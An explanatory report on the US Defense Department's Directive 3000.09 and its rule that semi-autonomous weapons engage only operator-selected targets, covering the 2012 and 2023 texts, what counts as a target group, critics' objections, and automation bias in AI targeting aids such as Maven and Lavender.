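# The requirement that semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets selected by a human operator

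## What the requirement says and where it comes from

The United States Department of Defense sorts weapons with automated functions by who chooses the target. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the weapon is intended, once activated, to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The rule is in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed in November 2012 and the department reissued in January 2023.

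Suppose an officer on a warship sees several vessels on her radar display, decides to hit one of them, an enemy frigate, and fires a missile at it. The frigate is the target. The officer is the operator, which the directive defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Her choice of the frigate is the selection, and the use of force against it is the engagement. The missile flies to where the frigate should be by then and switches on its seeker, the sensor and processing that find a ship and follow it. The seeker picks up a hull and the missile homes in. Weapons of this kind are called "fire and forget" because the operator has nothing more to do after launch.

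The missile searched, found something and steered into it on its own. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued directive, nevertheless explicitly lists fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the target before launch. That classification rests on the assumption that the seeker will find the ship the officer chose. The directive requires crews to use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the area the seeker searches when it turns on. So even in the simplest case, the missile is not certain to hit the ship the officer chose.

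### Three categories and the line between them

If the frigate fires a salvo of missiles back and the officer turns on her ship's automatic defences, she is using an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The defences detect the incoming missiles, choose which to shoot at and fire, while she watches and can stop them. If she instead never picks out the frigate, and sends a missile to patrol a stretch of sea and strike any warship that matches a stored profile, the missile is an autonomous weapon in the full sense, because after activation it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

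The directive has only two main categories, semi-autonomous and autonomous. Operator-supervised weapons fall inside the autonomous category because the ability to stop an engagement does not count as having chosen its target. The classification depends on who selects the target, regardless of how much live control anyone has afterwards. The officer's anti-ship missile is therefore semi-autonomous even if it cannot be recalled after launch, while the defensive system she can halt at any second is autonomous.

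It also doesn't depend on how much is automated. As long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the final approach. None of the three definitions mentions artificial intelligence. A missile with sophisticated image recognition can be semi-autonomous, while a fairly crude one that hits the first radar source it detects can be autonomous.

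A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyberspace capabilities, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. The requirement therefore matters most for weapons that help find the target after a person has chosen it.

### What the department changed between 2012 and 2023

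The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included the restriction in two places. The first was the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which has changed little since. The second was a sentence in paragraph 4.c.(1) that required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system would not select and engage any target that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator". The amended version of May 2017, "Change 1", updated titles and references but left that sentence unchanged, so it stood for a little over ten years.

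The 2023 text omits it, along with every use of the phrase "human operator". The passages on selection appear side by side below.

| Matter | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects, in the definition of semi-autonomous | "selected by a human operator" | "selected by an operator" |
| The condition on automated functions | "human control is retained over the decision to select" | "operator control is retained over the decision to select" |
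| Operator | "A person who operates a weapon system" | "A person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
| Target selection | a "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | no definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", with examples |
| Lost communications on unmanned platforms | no engagement of targets not "previously selected by an authorized human operator" | no such sentence |
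| An engagement that the weapon cannot complete as intended | "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | they "will ensure" the required behaviour | they "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |

Dropping the word "human" from "human operator" probably changes nothing. Both versions define an operator as a person, so the word was redundant, and software cannot be an operator under either version. The supervised category also changed its name from "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised", with the same meaning.

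In 2012, target selection was defined as a determination that force is to be used on something, which is plainly a decision, but in 2023 this became an identification. "Identifying potential targets" is also on the list of jobs that software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon, so one word now covers both a task the machine may perform and the act reserved for the operator. The two are still distinct, because selection means identification "for engagement" and the operator must retain the *decision* to select, but the distinction is less clear than it was in 2012.

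Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the rewrite was meant to make the language clearer and was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The document grew from 15 pages to 24, with new paragraphs of ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons in the additions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the rewrite the first major policy update in a decade when it introduced a commentary by Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) was critical of the new directive but, like Horowitz, judged that it revised the old policy without radically changing it. It thought both the ethical and the legal dangers of autonomous weapons called for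 much more.

### What carries the restriction now

If Horowitz was right, the remaining text makes it reasonable to infer that the drafters thought the lost-link sentence was redundant.

If a developer builds an armed drone that picks new targets for itself whenever its radio link fails, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, at least in that mode, because it is intended to select and engage targets without an operator. Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, the extra approval by top officials that many autonomous weapons need, but only if they have no mode intended to function autonomously. The drone therefore loses the exemption. Likewise, commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories.

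Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and it let the weapon "seek" input rather than requiring it to "obtain" input. On a natural reading of the new wording, an unanswered request is no longer enough.

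So the replacement is broader than the deleted sentence, which applied only to unmanned platforms and only when communications failed. It is also looser, because the old sentence required a design that prevented a specific behavior under a specific fault, while the definition and the exemption depend on what the weapon is intended to do. If a software error made a drone choose its own targets under jamming, though nobody meant it to, its design would have breached the 2012 sentence. Under the 2023 text the drone is still semi-autonomous, and the error counts as a "failure". The directive calls for failures to be rare and limited in their effects, which its glossary explains as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

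The word "authorized" also disappeared with the old sentence. Under the 2012 wording, when the link was down, an earlier target selection counted only if an authorized operator had made it. The 2023 definition requires only that an operator select the target. The rules of engagement and the chain of command determine whether that operator had the authority to do so.

### Neither a ban nor a human in every loop

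Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, nor does it require that a human always be "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each engagement. Both mistakes are common, even among people who might be expected to know.

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 text from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says "He is simply wrong" and describes a four-star general, Mike Murray of Army Futures Command, as confused too. The 2023 rewrite was supposed to clear up the confusion, but in June 2026 a Defense Department official made much the same claim. NOTUS's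 *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive permits autonomous weapons and sets out a procedure for approving them. It defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets with no further operator input after activation. Senior officials review them before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive and non-lethal uses are exempt from that review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

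The official's claim can be read charitably, since somebody always decides to send the weapon, and the directive requires that all these weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But judgment about whether to switch on a weapon in a given place is different from judgment about whether to hit a particular ship, and the directive accepts the first in place of the second when a weapon is approved as autonomous. The directive has also never defined "appropriate", as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

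The requirement that semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected is closer in form to a definition than to the prohibition it sounds like. A weapon that picks its own targets is not banned. It is classed as autonomous instead, and its developers must usually get it through senior review. Even the 2012 sentence worked this way in the end. It set a condition that semi-autonomous weapons had to meet to follow ordinary approval procedures, and a weapon intended for use outside that condition could still go to the senior officials for permission. The requirement has always made removing the operator's choice subject to this extra review, so how much it restrains developers depends on how demanding the review is in practice.

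### The update ordered in June 2026

The text is due to change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, which put the deadline at 3 September, and ordered a review every year. (The Secretary of War is the Secretary of Defense. The department has had "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records.)

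The memorandum specifies little about what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and for the directive to fit the memorandum's general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It mentions neither operators nor target selection. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon could meet that standard without anyone having selected its targets. The memorandum does not instruct the department to abandon the semi-autonomous category, but it would allow the department to redefine it.

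People outside the Pentagon were arguing over the definitions well before the deadline. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a more modest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that would write the 2023 review process into law and require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, Liang reports.

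By 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had come to light. The trade website Tech Jacks Solutions described an update as "independently confirmed" on a page that was online by 8 June, three days after the memorandum, but it acknowledged that its sources may refer to an earlier revision, most likely that of 2023. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a Pentagon memo of 30 November with milestones for a new four-star drone command, which is to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. The milestones she reports do not include a new Directive 3000.09.

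The lack of a published new text is weak evidence that none was signed, because the department could have signed one and withheld it. The June memorandum also provided for its own classified annex. On the public record, however, the definitions of January 2023 are still in force.

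## What an operator may select: one target, a group, but not a class

Under the 2023 directive, an operator selects a target by identifying it for engagement. The Department of Defense explains little more about what selection involves.

The operator need not see the target. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who fires at enemy aircraft beyond visual range. A computer has identified the aircraft, typically from radar, and the pilot has no picture of them. She considers the computer's report, their altitude and speed, the electronic signals used to distinguish friend from foe, and what she knows of the situation, then decides to attack that particular aircraft or group. This counts as a selection, although nearly everything she knows about the target came from a machine.

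The definition requires the operator to select either one particular target or one "specific target group". It leaves open how long before the strike the operator may make the selection, whether the selection expires, and how the operator should describe the target to the weapon.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the new definition of that last term the most significant clarification in the directive. He writes that the term had caused "considerable confusion" and that it affects how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon can have. Besides a formation of tanks, the glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular flotilla of vessels. The definition excludes general classes of target, presumably including "armoured vehicles", and specific types, such as one model of tank or aircraft.

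Whether an operator may select a set of ships doesn't depend on how many there are. She may select a flotilla of thirty, but not "frigates of this model", even if the enemy has only two of them, though she could select each of the two. A flotilla is in effect a list of ships, even if nobody has written it down, and a ship that never belonged to it doesn't join by sailing nearby. A model is only a description, so any ship that fits it becomes a target when it appears, including ships the operator has never heard of. A useful check on a supposed selection is therefore whether a newcomer could become a target without a further human choice.

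### From a coordinate to a type of object

Target descriptions vary in how much they leave the weapon to determine, from almost nothing to a great deal. The directive does not rank them this way, but its definitions settle most of the cases below.

| How the operator describes the target | What the weapon has to work out | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed coordinate | How to reach the place | Semi-autonomous |
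| An object that the seeker is already following | Where the object is going | Semi-autonomous |
| An image or signature of one object | Whether the thing it finds is that object | Semi-autonomous |
| A particular group | Which objects belong to the group, and which to attack first | Semi-autonomous |
| A type of object, inside an area and a time window | Whether anything there fits the type | Disputed |
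| A type of object, anywhere | Where to look, and whether anything fits the type | Autonomous, and in breach of the limits on time and area |

A satellite-guided bomb flies to a point where the operator knows there is a target. If the target is a lorry that has since driven off, the bomb strikes the road, because it cannot choose another target. A missile that locks on before launch is already tracking its target when it leaves the aircraft.

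If the weapon instead carries an image, it has to determine whether the object it finds is the one the operator chose. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that weapons might come to recognise a specific tank, ship or aircraft by its unique signature, which implies that they generally couldn't yet. If the operator chooses one frigate, the missile's image of it also fits its sister ships. The missile is still semi-autonomous, because that classification depends on what the operator chose.

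This mismatch dates back to the earliest guided weapons. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It could not distinguish the chosen ship's propeller from another's. Scharre and Horowitz still count it as a weapon for striking chosen targets, because submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found.

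When an operator selects a group, the weapon must also determine which member to attack first. Software may prioritise selected targets, so an operator who selects a flotilla need not decide which of its ships to sink. If she sends several weapons, they must also divide the targets among themselves.

Suppose an operator orders a weapon to attack any tank of a given model inside a five-kilometre square during the next half hour. On its face this is not a selection, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. Limiting the time and area doesn't make it one, since the directive's limits on time and area apply to autonomous weapons too. Scharre takes those limits to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, which rules out a weapon that hunts a type of object anywhere until its fuel runs out. If such limits were enough to make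 a weapon semi-autonomous, no weapon the department could field would be autonomous.

The argument for the other side comes from the directive's treatment of fire-and-forget missiles. When the fighter pilot uses a missile that locks on after launch, Scharre and Horowitz explain, the missile has no data on the particular aircraft she has chosen. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. In effect, it is programmed to attack a type of object in a certain place at a certain time. The directive lists such missiles as semi-autonomous, and the tank hunter might be programmed in the same way. But the pilot knows which aircraft are there and has decided to attack them, while the tank hunter's operator may not know which tanks, if any, are in the square.

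A commander could still present a class of targets as a group. Suppose intelligence reports place an enemy tank battalion somewhere in a valley, but nobody has located any of its tanks. The battalion is a particular formation, so a commander could claim to have selected it and then send weapons to attack any tank they find in the valley. That order is really directed at a class, because it would also make targets of any other unit's tanks there, which nobody chose. The directive doesn't specify how much an operator must know about a group before selecting it. Just Security makes a related complaint that the department has never made clear how tightly bound a specific target group must be.

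### Harpy and the weapons that need a target

The standard example of a weapon that finds its own targets is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars by diving into them. In its autonomous mode, according to CSIS, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. The people who launch it don't know which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit any. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, acknowledges that it is autonomous. The Harpy has existed since the early 1990s, and a weapon like it needs only conventional software, not machine learning.

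The American HARM missile also destroys enemy radars, but Scharre and Horowitz calculate that it can stay in the air for far less time than a Harpy. A HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres per hour or less, which takes at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. A crew that fires a HARM with no particular radar in mind will probably waste it, but they can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is because the drone has hours to find one.

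Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering weapon such as the Harpy may have a sensor and algorithm no more sophisticated than a guided missile's, and that both may recognise only a class of targets. But the Harpy can search for longer and over more ground, which changes what its operators have to know before they launch it.

The United States once had a weapon of this sort, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which it withdrew in the 1990s. It also developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile that would have searched for tanks, but never deployed it. Under the current definitions, both would count as autonomous when sent to search for a class of targets.

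An operator could select a single radar for a Harpy to attack on a particular flight. But because the Harpy also has an autonomous mode, a Pentagon office that wanted one would still have to take it through senior review.

The encapsulated torpedo mine attacks a class of targets but seems to fall outside the directive, which excludes mines and makes no exception for this type. The mine sits in the sea until a passing ship activates it, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. Scharre and Horowitz consider it arguably closer to a loitering weapon than to an ordinary mine.

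### The formation that scatters

A group can also change after the operator has selected it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to meet the definition of a specific target group. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

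Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft saw ten tanks that can average 30 kilometres per hour across country. After five minutes, each could be anywhere in a circle of less than 20 square kilometres around the place where it was seen. After 20 minutes, the circle would have a radius of 10 kilometres and cover about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks of the same model may have been inside this larger circle all along.

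The operator may have selected ten particular vehicles. If so, all ten remain selected wherever they go, and an eleventh tank is not selected even if it is parked beside one of them. This is the most natural reading of what she wanted, since she presumably cared about destroying the tanks rather than their arrangement. But such a selection is hard for the drones to act on, because unless something has tracked the tanks since she made it, the drones have to tell the original ten from others that look the same.

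Alternatively, she selected the formation itself. The glossary requires a "discrete" group, and ten tanks hidden in separate woods across 300 square kilometres are hardly one. On this reading, the selection has lapsed for all ten, and the drones must break off or obtain further input from the operator. A brigade commander might find this absurd, because the enemy could cancel an attack by spreading out.

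The most permissive reading presumes that every tank of the right model inside the circle belongs to the formation. But then the swarm is searching an area for a type of object, and the eleventh tank becomes a target because it was there. According to Just Security, searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even within a bounded area. It adds that if the swarm then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

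The directive's text doesn't specify which of these readings is correct. The best interpretation is probably that the ten tanks stay selected, but the drones may attack only those they can distinguish from other tanks. In a desert where reconnaissance has found no other armour for 30 kilometres around, any tank the drones find is almost certainly one of the ten. On a crowded front, a human would have to select the target again unless the drones had tracked it continuously. This matches the rule for fire-and-forget missiles, which depends on the probability that only selected targets are in the area the seeker searches. Whether the drones may attack a selected tank would then depend on what else is nearby, which is awkward in a definition but sensible in a rule meant to prevent mistakes.

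### Whether a human choice is enough

The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the semi-autonomous category was far too broad. He noted that the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon every technical ability an autonomous one might have, except target selection. The operator can select a target before the weapon starts looking for it, and so can send the weapon out to hunt. Gubrud wrote that if the only criterion is that a human nominates the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous, provided its orders didn't come from a computer.

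The joke is apt because the machine in the 1984 film kills the wrong people even though its target is one specific woman. It has only her name and her city, so it works through the women of that name in the telephone book.

Gubrud's real example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classified as semi-autonomous. Based on a video from its manufacturer, he described a missile that could avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, identify its target among nearby ships and plan its final approach without contact with a human decision maker. As such a missile nears an unknown ship, its computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database and calculate how well the ship matches. Its designers cannot require certainty before it attacks, because it would then never hit anything. So even if a person has chosen a ship, the missile still has to determine which of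 the ships it detects is the chosen one. Gubrud considered this a decision to kill that people had delegated to a machine.

Scharre and Horowitz had published their defence of the distinction two months earlier, partly in response to criticism from Gubrud. The distinction concerns what the person decides. Someone who fires a homing missile at a frigate has decided to destroy that frigate, and can consider what the ship is, where it is and who is likely to be near it. Someone who launches a loitering weapon has decided that it should destroy ships of some kind if it comes across them. Because they don't know which ships those will be, they can consider only what is generally true of the area. To make this difference explicit, Scharre and Horowitz proposed defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged".

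They also argued that if a homing seeker "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Wren torpedo, and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion, because the debate was about the future. He would call a weapon autonomous if it can complete an engagement without further human intervention. Since nobody could plausibly ban every existing weapon that meets this test, he proposed that a treaty list the classes it would still allow.

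Scharre and Horowitz are right that the two decisions differ, and Gubrud's definition would obscure this by putting a missile fired at an identified frigate in the same category as a Harpy. But their argument also relies heavily on the fact that guided munitions of the time could search only briefly and over a small area, so a crew had to know its target or waste the weapon. A crew whose missile can search for one ship among many no longer has to be so careful. The crew may still have made a real choice, but it limits the missile only as far as the missile can recognise what they chose.

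Gubrud's objection is weaker against the 2023 text than against the earlier one he read. He asked whether an operator could specify a target by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behaviour. The 2023 definition excludes types, and its exclusion of general classes presumably also rules out "anything hostile" or "anything that is shooting". It does not address his complaint about recognition. He suggested that, for weapons just short of full autonomy, an accountable operator could be required to take deliberate action before the system treats sensor data as a previously selected target. The directive does not require this.

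### The Red Cross committee's test

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz listed the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, among the bodies whose definitions of autonomous weapons resembled the Pentagon's. But in a position paper of May 2021 the committee emphasised what triggers the strike. It regards a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it applies force in response to what its sensors detect and on the basis of a generalised target profile. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as a certain radar signal or the heat and shape of a tank. The committee adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

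This test and the directive often lead to the same classification. A searching Harpy is autonomous under both, because a match with its library triggers the attack and no operator has selected the radar. A satellite-guided bomb is not autonomous under either, because it flies to a coordinate without comparing anything to a profile.

The directive and the committee's test probably classify the American sensor fuzed weapon differently. This bomb releases smaller munitions over a group of tanks, and each munition has its own seeker to home in on them. Scharre and Horowitz treat it as a weapon for targets that a person has chosen. Its flight is so short, and the area it can search so small, that the crew must know exactly which group of vehicles it is attacking. Those vehicles are a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive. But the crew does not choose which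 vehicle each munition will hit, or exactly when and where. That depends on which vehicle matches the target profile, so the weapon is autonomous under the committee's test. A civilian lorry driving among the tanks could be hit if it fits the profile, even though the crew selected only the tanks.

A defender of the weapon could reply that its specific target is the whole group, which the crew knows. The disagreement is therefore over whether a group can count as a "specific target". The directive's glossary allows this, but the committee's formula leaves the question open.

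As a semi-autonomous weapon, the sensor fuzed weapon is exempt from senior review. The committee recommends that states restrict the targets of autonomous weapons, limit how long and over what area they operate, and ensure that people can supervise them and intervene in time. If it were classed as autonomous, the sensor fuzed weapon would easily meet the limits on time and area because its flight is short, but a person would have hardly any time to intervene.

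## When software proposes the targets the operator selects

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select its target, but Directive 3000.09 lets software point out possible targets to her. This is an old practice. In 1956, the US Navy began developing a computerised system to control the air defence of its task forces. CNAS (2021) describes how the military later automated more of the work, including pointing out potential targets to human operators.

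Modern decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe possible targets for a human to decide on, can produce far more proposals than older ones. The directive's definition of selecting a target covers an operator who approves a proposal because it appeared on her screen, as well as one who examines it and agrees with it. Only the second has selected a target in the full sense, but the two approvals look the same to an observer.

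### From a sensor to a dot on a map

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 experiment in using software to search drone footage.

Maven starts with data from more than 150 kinds of sensor, including video, radar and radio signals, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. An image-recognition program searches the pictures for people, vehicles and equipment. It classifies each object it detects, records its location, and marks it as friendly, enemy or civilian. The system combines these detections with other intelligence and can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Other software then suggests a weapon for each target.

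Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, described what its user sees as "Google Earth for war", a map covered in white dots, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Each dot carries information such as coordinates, elevation, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon official's demonstration of how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow with options for the commander.

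A dot on the map leaves out much of the information behind it. Suppose the image program gives an object a score of 0.6 for being a missile launcher, 0.3 for a lorry and 0.1 for a crane. If the display simply labels it a launcher, the operator can't tell that a lorry scored half as high. Somebody also had to decide how high a score an object needs before it appears. The operator may not know whether that threshold is low, which fills the map with false targets, or high, which leaves out real ones. The label also doesn't show how old the information is.

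The Department of Defense directive should help by requiring that a weapon's technologies and data sources be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" and that the operator's interface support informed decisions about engagements. Scharre notes that the transparency clause was new in 2023 and connects it with deep learning, which underlies modern image recognition and often produces results that are hard to explain.

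However, the directive applies only to weapon systems. The fire-control computer on a warship is part of a weapon, but Maven is planning software that can supply targets to many weapons. CSIS has proposed treating such software as a weapon system in its own right, which suggests that the present text doesn't clearly do so. The transparency rules may therefore cover a missile but not the software that proposed its target.

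### A thousand proposals

If the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and a reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones, she approves 855 right targets. She also approves any wrong ones she fails to catch.

| Right proposals, out of 1,000 | Errors the reviewer catches | Targets approved | Wrong targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Half | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
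| 900 | A tenth | 945 | 90 (9.5%) |
| 900 | No review at all | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| 990 | A tenth | About 950 | 9 (0.9%) |

The reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors barely reduces the share of wrong targets, although she appears to be working. She rejects 55 proposals, but 45 of them are good. If she had rejected 5% of the list at random, 10% of the targets she approved would still have been wrong. To judge her work, her headquarters would have to plant known errors among the proposals and see how many she catches, because a count of her rejections doesn't show how many were correct. To get the share of wrong targets below 1%, she would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 errors.

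In the last row, where 99% of the proposals are right, even a poor reviewer approves a list with a much smaller share of wrong targets than a careful reviewer could produce from the weaker software. Improving the software can therefore matter more than improving the reviewer.

But software that is 99% right in testing may do much worse in a war. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data. That figure is for objects in sensor data, and the proportion of strike proposals that are wrong could be very different. Still, if only 600 of the 1,000 proposals were right, a reviewer who caught a tenth of the errors would approve 930 targets, and 39% of them would be wrong.

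### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 rewrite, and Lauren Kahn studied both among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly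 varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. If the same is true of soldiers, an operator who takes a short introductory course could be more inclined to defer to her software than one who takes none.

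It is hard to tell from these rates how much of the deference was misplaced, because the advice was sometimes right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, addressed some of this by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

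The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians would follow it. Across all advice, human and algorithmic, the cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the civilians' rate hardly differed.

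The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant didn't switch after correct advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with an algorithm advising in four of every nine, which would produce about 524 trials. The researchers had 516 from the cadets, so these probably include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change.

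The cadets' results are encouraging, but cadets aren't working targeteers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). Kahn and colleagues also couldn't establish that the training caused the difference.

A larger difficulty is that participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they received any advice, so the experiments tested whether an algorithm could change a judgment they had already made. An operator reviewing Maven's proposals sees the software's answer first and may never form her own. The experiments could easily understate automation bias in that situation, particularly among people who review hundreds of mostly correct proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more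 automation-bias errors when the aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Vincennes and the Patriot battery

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and missiles. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own incorrect judgment. People often cite the disaster instead as an early example of misplaced faith in a computer.

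In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In a second accident soon afterwards, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe an error in an automated decision aid that led to a series of human and machine failures. The army's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse. A crew that shows "automation bias" by following such a practice isn't necessarily gullible, because the army has in effect already decided how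 much the crew should trust the software.

A standing order to trust the computer would probably have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, while an order to distrust it might have saved the Tornado but would have been useless or harmful aboard the Vincennes. Each crew needed a way to check, in the minute or so available, whether the computer was right in that case.

### What Lavender's reviewers are said to have done

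The most serious allegation of empty review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants and proposes people, rather than objects, as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used it in Gaza with very little checking. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine, reviewers mainly confirmed that the person was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

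The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one, that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the magazine's figures were accurate, one officer could review 1,000 names in five and a half hours, and the result would resemble the second row of the table. Checking that a target is male would catch women the system had listed by mistake but hardly any of the other errors.

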